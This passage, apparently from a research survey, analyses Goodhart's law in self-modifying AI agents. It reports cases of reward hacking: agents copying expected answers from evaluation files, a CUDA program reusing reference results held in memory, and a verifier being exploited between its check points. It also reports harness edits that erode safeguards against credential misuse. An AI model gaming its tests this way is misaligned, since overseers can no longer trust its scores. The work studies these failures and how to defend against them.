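If errors tend to be larger for worse candidates, selecting for a higher measured gain can lower the true gain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal model to errors that are correlated with the true gain. If a is the variance of the true gain, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average true gain changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each extra point of measured gain. This is always positive when a is larger than b. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the average true gain falls by a quarter of a point for each extra measured point.

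El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. Exploits tend towards the strong form. An edit that makes the test program report success can score perfectly without repairing anything, so scores may be most inflated for some of the worst agents.

### Overoptimisation curves

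Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its comparisons between answers, then selected or trained a language model to score well on these imperfect copies.

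One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A gate that picks the best of n candidates does much the same. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a different formula.

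Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. A larger language model didn't overoptimise noticeably more, though the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

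Later work found that the rise and fall is common but not universal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues observed it in 2024 even in methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which also identified conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks the answers correctly.

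Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They sampled 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 answers from a language model, so they could have missed rare extreme scores. They suggest that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from errors related to quality.

The decline can also be steep. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions learned to cite more sources and use more legal language. Its proxy reward rose, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. On a smaller set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% across three early measurements while the proxy reward rose.

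Retraining the reward model on new judgements slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each successive round helps less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that the total benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 20 adds as much as going from one to two.

### The same gate with different proposals

These curves come from a proxy that stays fixed while the answers change. A gate can also stay fixed while the proposals change. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are real improvements, 1% exploit the test and the other 89% do neither. The gate passes 80% of the real improvements, all of the exploits and 5% of the rest. Later the agent learns from past verdicts, and exploits become 30% of its proposals.

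| Type of change | Chance of passing | Share of proposals: before, after | Share of accepted changes: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 80% | 10%, 10% | 59%, 20% |
| Exploit | 100% | 1%, 30% | 7%, 73% |
| Neither | 5% | 89%, 60% | 33%, 7% |

At first, exploits make up about 7% of accepted changes. After the proposer has learned, they make up 73%, even though the gate still passes each type of change at the same rate.

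The gate's overall error rate, meaning the share it accepts of changes that are not real improvements, has risen from 6% to 37%. Each figure is correct for the set of proposals it was measured on. Because the error rate depends on the proposals as well as the gate, a designer can't assume that a measured rate still holds after the proposer has adapted.

The designer could easily miss the problem when first testing the gate. If 1% of proposals are exploits, a sample of 100 contains none about 37% of the time. The later rise in the gate's acceptance rate, from 13% of proposals to 41%, may even look like progress.

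Learning from accepted changes is enough to produce this kind of shift. Suppose someone retrains the proposer after every round so that its proposals match the mix of types in the changes just accepted. Starting from the original proposals, the mix changes as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | Real improvements | Exploits | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 13% |
| 1 | 59% | 7% | 57% |
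| 2 | 84% | 13% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 85% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 90% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 98% |

Retraining helps a lot at first because it removes most of the useless proposals. After that, exploits gradually replace real improvements. Exploits always pass the test and real improvements pass only 80% of the time, so the ratio of exploits to improvements grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. The acceptance rate rises throughout, while the share of real improvements peaks and then falls, much like the gold score in the 2022 experiments.

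This model is only an illustration. It is optimistic in assuming that real improvements never run out, and pessimistic in assuming that nobody notices the exploits.

It also shows that a stricter statistical test for noise can make the problem worse, unless the gate also gets better at rejecting exploits. Suppose the stricter test accepts only 10% of the real improvements but still passes every exploit. Among the accepted changes, exploits then equal real improvements in the first round and outnumber them ten to one in the second.

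### Recorded cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), by an AI research engineer, describes several such failures in systems that used one language model to rewrite prompts and another to score the results. One system tried to improve a model that rated code from 1 to 5. It scored the model by how far its ratings were, on average, from a set of reference ratings.

A proposed edit replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then produced text that the harness couldn't parse, and the harness recorded a rating of 3 for everything without reporting an error. The reference ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the original model's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate accepted the empty guide, and only a person's audit exposed it.

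In another of Wahi's systems, agents had to analyse 47 contract cases. They found files from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and scored 100%. Without access to the files, the same setup scored 68.1%. The cheating came to light because one case was faulty: its expected answer was to report a full stop as a serious violation. The agents gave that answer, which no honest analysis would produce.

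A third edit filled the agent's explanations with terms that made the judge more likely to approve them. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. An exploit can also originate outside the proposer. When a data-loading error marked some contract violations as acceptable, the loop deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match the wrong labels.

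Wahi's account is a single-author field report based on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, with one run per result. It shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

Sakana AI had a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing fast programs for graphics processors. The system scored a program by its speed if its output matched a reference result. In February 2025 the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. After outside users questioned the results, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. A program could pass the correctness check by reusing the reference result already in memory, and it ran fast because it skipped the calculation. Speedups have no fixed upper limit, so errors like this can easily rise to the top of a ranking.

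Mathematical verifiers can have loopholes too. In 2025 Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, on a large collection of mathematical problems, using a verifier to score each proposed solution. They reported that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the verifier, for example when the verifier checked a continuous condition only at separate points. If a verifier checks that a curve stays above zero at 1,000 points, a candidate can dip below zero between them and score better than any valid curve. The verifier computes the score correctly, but it checks a weaker condition than the problem requires.

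Evaluators who know about the cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure includes work the model didn't do as intended, but the lower one may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If a gate compared two models by time horizon, this choice alone could reverse its verdict.

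Somebody noticed each of these exploits, often because a result looked too good, so the cases can't show how many less obvious exploits have passed the test.

### An economic model of what the test omits

A test can also distort an agent's work without any exploit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its work, of which the test measures only K. The true value of quality i has weight wᵢ, and the test gives it weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the test influences the agent. The agent then behaves as if the weights were

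- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the test measures
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't

Wang and Huang prove that, if effort has diminishing returns, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and the total value of its work is lower than it could be. They adapt a 1991 theorem by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks.

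Suppose the bug-fixing agent divides its effort between repairs and readable code. Both have a true weight of 1, but the test gives repairs a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0. If λ is one half, the agent acts as if repairs had weight 1 and readability one half. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into repairs instead of the ideal 50%, which lowers the total value by 5%.

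The theorem is general, but it depends on both the limits of the test and the assumption that the agent's behaviour fits this pattern of weights. Reward hacking in the theorem's sense can also include simple neglect, such as untidy code, with no attempt to fool anyone.

If enough pairs of an agent's tools interact, the number of qualities that matter grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang also prove that the share of these qualities the test covers then falls towards zero as tools are added, unless evaluation effort grows as quickly as the number of qualities. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, and the designers can test five qualities per tool. They would cover 50 of 55 qualities with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools.

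Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion must therefore grow, but their proof relies on a relationship that their earlier theorem doesn't establish. The example above shows how that relationship can fail. Adding 98 more unmeasured qualities of equal weight to the original two reduces the test's coverage from 50% of the qualities to 1%. The lost value also falls, from 5% to about 0.5%, because the agent divides its effort correctly among the 99 unmeasured qualities and overinvests only in repairs. Low coverage therefore doesn't always mean a large loss. The harm depends on what the test omits and how strongly the test shapes the agent.

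Wang and Huang label the model's best-known claims about very capable agents as conjectures. They suggest that above some level of capability, an agent would start to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. Near that threshold, a more capable agent could be worse for its users. They assume that evaluation covers no more, and possibly less, as agents become more capable, and their proof is incomplete. The conjectures don't yet give designers a threshold to look for.

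### When reused benchmarks hold up

There is good evidence that heavy reuse of a benchmark can do less damage than theory allows. By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

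Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same, and improvements on the old sets went with even larger improvements on the new ones. If the earlier improvements had come merely from fitting models to the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that reuse of the old test sets explained little of the drop.

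Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers decide the final ranking on separate hidden data. In most competitions the public and hidden scores agreed closely, even though people submitted many times.

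These studies are a good reason not to treat the worst-case bounds on reuse as forecasts. The studies apply best to a gate with thousands of test tasks and a proposer that submits ordinary changes. But Hu and Tang found a large gap between gate scores and real accuracy in loops that reused only 16 tasks. Wahi saw a similar gap after tuning a judge on 15 code directories. The judge agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of those directories, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. Most of the ratings in the full set came from another model, so differences between the ratings may explain part of that gap.

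The competitors in these studies also had little access to the scoring. On Kaggle, they submitted predictions, which someone else's program scored. An agent that edits its own harness may be able to change its logs, find the expected answers or learn what a judge model scores highly. Automated proposers can also try many more changes than a person would.

Even identical scores on old and new tests can be misleading, because both tests may have the same loophole. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether progress carried over to new images under the same scoring rule. That is the right check for an agent that has fitted particular tasks, but it would not expose one like node 114, which could have earned a perfect score on any number of new tasks judged by the same detector.

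## How safeguards the score does not measure are lost

A change can make an agent less safe without exploiting the test. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's prompt contains the rules "Never delete a file you did not create" and "Ask the user before you delete anything." Either rule is enough to protect the user's files. If an edit removes one, the agent behaves as before, and even a test designed to catch deleted files finds none before or after the edit. But the agent no longer has a backup if the remaining rule fails.

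### Losing a backup

*Masked Erosion* calls such a deletion masked, because the remaining safeguard hides its effect. The preprint measures the loss as margin, the smallest number of safeguards that would have to fail for harm to appear. An agent counts as unprotected if it causes the harm in more than 5% of runs on tasks that invite it. With invented figures, the two file rules look like this:

| Rules in the prompt | Runs in which the agent deletes a user's file | Margin |
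|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 2 |
| Either one alone | 0% | 1 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 |

If a gate scores only repairs, deleting either rule doesn't lower the score. If every proposal deletes one of them, and a greedy gate accepts 36% of edits that don't affect repairs, both rules will be gone after about six proposals on average. A gate that also tests for deleted files will reject the second deletion, which raises harm from 0% to 60%, but the test can't detect the first, which leaves harm at 0%. The agent then depends on a single rule, though its scores look the same as they did with two.

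### Four safeguards in two simulated workplaces

The researchers studied this in two environments. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the agent's notes hold login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the app contains another user's working credentials, which the task never requires. Four safeguards protect against misuse:

- Each note names its owner.
- The agent may use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
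- After logging in, the agent must check whose account it has entered.
- The agent may use only credentials that belong to the requester.

In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent handles tickets for clearing out old entries, and the notes in trap tasks include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. OpsSim's four rules require the agent to stay within the ticket, ask the owner before deleting, avoid unnecessary admin rights, and do a trial run before deleting in bulk. In both environments a program detects the harm, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

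The researchers measured harm for all 16 subsets of the safeguards. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an AppWorld agent without safeguards misused credentials in 69% of runs on trap tasks. Naming the owners or matching the login each reduced this to below 1% on its own. The account check alone reduced it to 42%, and the requester-only rule alone to 17%. The full set had a margin of 2.

They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of these, the proposer deleted one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds. A typical batch contained 40 tasks, about four of them traps.

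In AppWorld, the greedy gate left the agent unprotected in five of six loops, four of which ended with no safeguards at all. The paired test left it unprotected in none of six. The deletions hardly affected task success, so the difference came mostly from how each gate handles noise. The greedy gate accepted 15 of 24 masked deletions, and the paired test accepted 2 of 42. The greedy gate's final agents did no better on new ordinary tasks, solving 36% compared with 40% for the original agent.

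The batches also gave no warning. The gates that looked only at success accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected, and none of the 114 trap tasks in the batches used for those decisions showed any new harm.

The paired test protected these agents by rejecting nearly every edit. It would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for greedy. Its errors add up over a long run, and would leave a projected 19% of loops unprotected by round 64 and 77% by round 200.

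### When a safeguard costs task success

A paired test protects a safeguard only if deleting it brings no real gain. Safeguards often slow an agent down, because asking an owner or doing a trial run takes time. With a limit of three steps per ticket, the OpsSim agent solved 30% of ordinary tickets when it had all four rules and 100% when it had none. The paired gate then lost protection in 7 of 12 loops, and the greedy gate in 11. With four steps, the rules barely reduced the share of tickets solved, and the losses fell to 2 loops for the paired gate and 5 for the greedy gate.

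The paired test hadn't malfunctioned. It is supposed to accept changes that really raise the score, and deleting a costly safeguard does.

To vary how much the rule about asking first lowered task success, the researchers made the owner fail to answer on some tickets, so that the rule blocked the work. When the rule lowered task success by 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points, the paired gate lost protection in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of six loops, respectively.

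They also varied the number of tasks per batch. When the rule lowered the score by 15 points, all six agents kept it under gates with 20 tasks and lost it under gates with 40, because a larger batch makes a real gain easier to detect. If deleting the rule loses no tasks, a paired test at the 5% level accepts the deletion once it wins at least five. A deletion that wins 15% of tasks would average three wins in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40.

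| Tasks per batch | Average number of wins | Chance of at least five wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 17% |
| 40 | 6 | 74% |

The larger batch is better at detecting that the agent works faster without the rule, so the gate is more likely to delete it. The split between six and none is partly luck, since the researchers had forecast about two losses with 20 tasks. With batches of 120, five of six agents lost the rule whether it lowered the score by only 3 points or by only 8. But those batches contained repeated tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

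### Reusing the harness with a weaker model

A lost backup causes no harm as long as the remaining safeguard works. A change of model can stop it from working, for example when an operator switches to a cheaper one and keeps the old harness. The researchers tested this by running the final AppWorld harnesses with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. They compared only harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek. The agent misused credentials in 30% of runs with harnesses from gates without a significance test, and in 0.4% of runs with harnesses from the paired gate.

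The two models rely on different safeguards. With the matching rule alone, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs on new trap tasks, compared with 57.5% for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, depended mainly on the owners' names. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept those names and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 when it kept only the names, and in 89 of 200 when the names were gone.

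The Qwen model solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the difference between the gates was just 2.5 points. The experiment shows that margin can matter after a model change, but upgrading may cause far less trouble than switching to a weaker model.

### Edits that an optimiser chose for itself

The planted deletions show what a gate lets through, but not what a real proposer would suggest. To find out, the researchers ran GEPA, the prompt optimiser, three times on the AppWorld harness without changing its code. GEPA scored candidates only on task success and kept a candidate if it beat its parent on four tasks.

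One GEPA run ended with the original harness. The other two kept the credential rules word for word but rewrote the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. With DeepSeek this caused no harm, because the rules overrode the instruction. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs under one rewritten harness and 5 of 40 under the other, compared with none of 80 under the original. A judge model had marked every safeguard in both rewritten harnesses as intact. The harm occurred on only a few tasks, so this is a case study and only weak evidence of how often GEPA causes such harm.

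In 18 further loops, a language model tried to make the harness cheaper and could rewrite the text freely. It rarely deleted whole rules, but it weakened the checks inside them. For example, it changed the account check so that the agent performed it only when it was unclear who owned a note. When this check was the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 38% of runs with the original wording and 63% with the new wording. Of the ten edits to safety text that the gates accepted, seven relaxed a check.

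### How far the experiments reach

Each environment had one kind of harm and four written rules, and nearly all the loops used planted deletions, so the results don't estimate how often deployed agents lose safeguards. A deleted rule also does no damage if the model behaves well without it. When the researchers removed a customer-service benchmark's rule about asking for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes.

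They registered 177 predictions, some of them after seeing related results. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Half of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. The misses didn't reverse any claim, but several effects were larger or smaller than expected, so the evidence supports the mechanism better than the exact numbers.

### Safety decline in other self-modifying agents

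Other studies find that agents become less safe as they adapt, even when nobody deletes a rule. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent a memory of strategies from its own software repairs. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and not as rules raised the rate only to 66.9%.

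In another of their experiments, an optimiser rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its score on programming problems, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose one, favouring detailed answers. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer can be the most dangerous. Neither the memory nor the workflow had to pass a safety test before it took effect.

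*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying personal assistants with copies that could not change. The modified agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed copies failed none, but this exaggerates the effect because the researchers searched for tests that only the modified agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the modified agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the fixed copies failed 833 (24%). Some of the damage was a direct loss of safeguards. For example, one agent changed a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request.

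Agents can also keep unsafe habits after the instructions that caused them are gone. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving past work as reusable skills. All 21 saved some unsafe procedures, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session without the unsafe instruction. Checking each skill when the agent saved and retrieved it cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

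Two changes can be safe separately and harmful together, as with the two file rules. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One edit adds Bob to the people who may use stored bank accounts, and another stores a bank account in memory. Bob gains access to the account only when both edits are made. They tested 1,411 pairs of changes that had each passed alone and found that 43 were harmful together. They also found 18 harmful triples in which every smaller combination was safe. A gate that tests each new version as a whole can still miss these combinations, because the test tasks may never use the changes together.

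### Freezing safeguards or testing without them

*Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposes "semantic floors". As *Masked Erosion* describes them, an edited safety check must behave like a reference version, not just be present. This requirement can catch a check that no longer does anything, but a masked deletion passes because behaviour under the current model stays the same. In a projection where every new version had to remain protected, no agent became unprotected, but the average margin fell to 1 within 64 rounds.

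One way to preserve the margin is to freeze the safety text, which in effect moves it into the protected layer. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, the system restored the original safety text before it tested each candidate. The final agents solved 72.5% of new ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in those loops, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six agents protected and lowered task success by about 5 points.

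Designers have to know which text to freeze. One of the four AppWorld agents added a tip elsewhere that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". Freezing the credential rules alone also wouldn't have stopped GEPA from rewriting the note template.

The other remedy is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time. In the two-rule example, if an edit deletes the rule about asking the user, the gate removes the remaining rule as a test. The agent then deletes files, so the gate rejects the edit. The table compares this gate with others on planted deletions in AppWorld, with six loops each.

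| Gate | Unprotected loops | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, rejecting new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with 120 harm tests per version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

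Testing the harness with each safeguard removed in turn protected the agents better against the model change than 120 tests of the complete harness did, with a similar number of runs. It needed 1,228 extra runs over the six loops. Each test used only 30 trap tasks, and a harness with a true harm rate of 10% would pass such a test about 18% of the time, so some agents still ended with a margin of 1.

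This gate lowered performance much more where safeguards slowed the agent down. In OpsSim with three steps, it kept every agent protected by retaining three of the four rules, but the agents solved 65% of ordinary tickets instead of 100%. The gate also tests whether the agent can do without a safeguard, but doesn't check whether the safeguard's wording is still strong. In all three loops where a language model could rewrite the text, the gate let it weaken the matching rule.

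## Combining proof, measurement and review

Testing an agent with each safeguard removed can reveal a loss that doesn't show in its ordinary score, but the evidence still comes from a sample of tasks. Designers who also want the wider coverage of a proof have to decide what to use each check for, and which one takes priority when their results conflict.

### Testing first and proving afterwards

A superoptimiser searches for a faster sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as the original. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes one called STOKE, which changes instructions at random and keeps the changes that help. Most random changes break the program, so the search needs a quick way to discard them.

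A solver can prove that two short programs always give the same result, but on the benchmark programs it managed fewer than 100 proofs a second. An emulator could run almost 500,000 tests a second. With 32 tests per candidate, STOKE's default, that is enough for about 15,000 candidates a second. STOKE therefore tests first and proves only what passes:

1. It runs the candidate on the tests and counts the bits that differ from the original program's output.
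2. If any bits differ, it skips the proof. The count still guides the search, because a program with few wrong bits may be close to a correct one.
3. If none differ, it asks the solver whether any starting state of the machine would make the two programs give different results.
4. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests.

Suppose the original program returns 1 when a 64-bit number is zero and 0 otherwise. A candidate that always returns 0 will almost certainly pass 32 random tests, since a random 64-bit number is zero about once in 18 billion billion tries. The solver finds the exception, zero, which becomes a new test that rejects similar candidates without another proof. Schkufza and colleagues report that only a few failed proofs are needed to produce tests that predict the solver's result well.

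STOKE measures speed rather than proving it. During the search, it estimates each candidate's speed by adding up the typical delays of its instructions. At the end, it times the best candidates and returns the fastest. For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, it found code that was 16 lines shorter than the output of a standard compiler at a high optimisation setting, and 1.6 times as fast.

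STOKE handles only code without loops, and its solver doesn't fully model 64-bit multiplication, assuming only that the same inputs give the same output. This can make the solver reject a correct rewrite, such as replacing x × 2 with x + x, but can't make it accept a wrong one. Alive2, which checks optimisations made by the LLVM compiler, also uses a solver to compare code before and after a change, but it follows loops for only a limited number of steps.

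A mistake in how the solver models the processor is more serious. *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) describes neural models trained to write faster programs. Some of the models' programs exploited gaps in the tests, and others exploited bugs in how the verifiers modeled the processor. The researchers therefore required programs to pass the tests and two verifiers, and had people check the reported results.

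### Protecting correctness while measuring performance

A designer can sometimes avoid proving each candidate correct by limiting what candidates may change. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for parts of Google's computing infrastructure. An engineer marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve's language models may rewrite and supplies the program that scores the results. The system can test candidates in stages, so only promising ones reach the tests that need the most computation.

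The table shows how four components were checked. A kernel is a low-level program for an accelerator chip, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Component | What AlphaEvolve could change | Protection against errors | What the engineers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduler | The formula that ranks machines for a job | The formula ranks only machines that can run the job | Wasted capacity, in a simulator and then across all data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average |
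| Matrix-multiplication kernel | The size of the blocks it divides matrices into | The mathematical operation stays the same | Running time on real TPUs | 23% faster on average |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | The circuit's description in code | Verification of the circuit's function, and validation by its designers | Area and power | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Attention code for language models | Instructions generated by a compiler | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts | Running time | Main kernel 32% faster |

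The scheduler shows the advantage of a narrow change. Suppose a job needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The existing system first excludes every machine with less than that available, and the new formula ranks the rest. Even a bad formula can only waste capacity, so measurement is enough to choose between formulas. Before installing the winning formula, the researchers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. For the kernel, they likewise kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search.

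Novikov and colleagues call both changes correct by construction, which is a narrower claim than a formal proof that the whole system works. For example, a different block size can change the order in which the kernel adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the output.

Candidates for the attention code could change the instructions themselves, so this protection wasn't available. Each candidate had to match the original on random inputs, but random inputs can miss rare cases, as the zero-testing program shows. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The paper describes this as human confirmation, not a machine-checked proof.

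Other design tools later found the same circuit simplification, which gives the change some independent support. It also means AlphaEvolve's proposal may have added little to the finished chip.

Some of these changes come close to self-modification. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, and the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But engineers controlled the scoring and decided what to install. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and the company's chief scientist called one of its circuits "counterintuitive yet efficient". A counterintuitive circuit is harder to judge by reading, so the formal and automatic checks matter more.

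*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data, describes a similar rule, under which only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool from which AlphaEvolve develops new ones. A gate for the bug-fixing agent could use a type check like L3M's to establish that a new tool only reads files, then a paired test to measure whether the tool helps.

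### Letting fixed rules overrule a model judge

Prompt edits rarely allow such a clean division, because judging them often requires another language model. Wahi responded to the failures described earlier with a gate called PROCTOR, in which fixed rules can overrule the model that reviews an edit. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third, the Teacher, reviews it. None of the three can apply a change or open files. Only a coordinating agent can, and every edit must pass three stages:

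1. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The limit on instructions rises to five for an approved restructuring.
2. The Teacher judges whether the edit is general, concise, well structured and possible to follow.
3. The coordinator applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It keeps the edit if the pass rate doesn't fall. Otherwise it asks for a revision, and after three failed attempts it restores the last good prompt.

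The Teacher can't overturn a mechanical check's rejection of an edit. Wahi calls the Teacher an advisor, but it can also veto edits, since an edit needs its approval to reach the third stage.

Running the cheap checks first also saves money. In one run with 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while running the cases used about 45 million.

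Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading an edit evidently isn't enough to predict its effect.

The other seven rejections are weaker evidence that the gate works. Two were of edits that added more than the one example the check allowed, but the drafting model had been told it could add three. Another was of the placeholder scoring guide, which Wahi lists as rejected but elsewhere describes as accepted.

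The fixed rules also do not test whether an answer is right. In the suites with free-form answers, a model judge still decides which cases pass, and that judge can be fooled. The edit that filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms followed the rules on form, so the Teacher would have had to notice it. The third stage also accepts ties. If a useless edit changes the results on eight cases, each equally likely to improve or worsen, the pass rate stays level or rises 64% of the time.

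### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi also tried to make a judge more accurate. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and each round changed its instructions. The figures below are numbers of directories, converted from percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge | Ratings that matched exactly, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 0.67 |
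| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change only moved the reasons ahead of the score and left the scoring guide as it was. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, reasons given first can influence the score, whereas reasons given afterward may be written to fit it.

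Wahi concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than giving it more advice. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Round 6 matched the reference ratings on five more directories than round 5 and only three more than the original judge. Even if round 6 had kept all of round 5's matches, a gain of five would only just pass a paired test at the 5% level. Each result also comes from a single run. The best version still disagreed with the reference ratings on almost half the directories, which is a good reason not to give such a judge the final decision.

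### What two checks catch together

Adding a check helps only if it catches bad changes that the existing ones miss. Suppose two checks each pass 5% of bad candidates. The chance that a bad candidate passes both is

P(passes A and B) = P(passes A) × P(passes B, given that it passes A)

If checks A and B each accept 5% of bad candidates and their errors are independent, 0.25% of bad candidates (5% × 5%) pass both. If every bad candidate that passes A also passes B, 5% pass both, and B adds no protection.

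B still rejects some good candidates. If A passes 80% of good candidates, B passes 70%, and the two checks are independent, 56% pass both. The table shows the results for 100 good and 900 bad candidates.

| Gate | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Bad share of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| A and B, errors independent | 56 | about 2 | 4% |
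| A and B, same bad candidates fool both | 56 | 45 | 45% |

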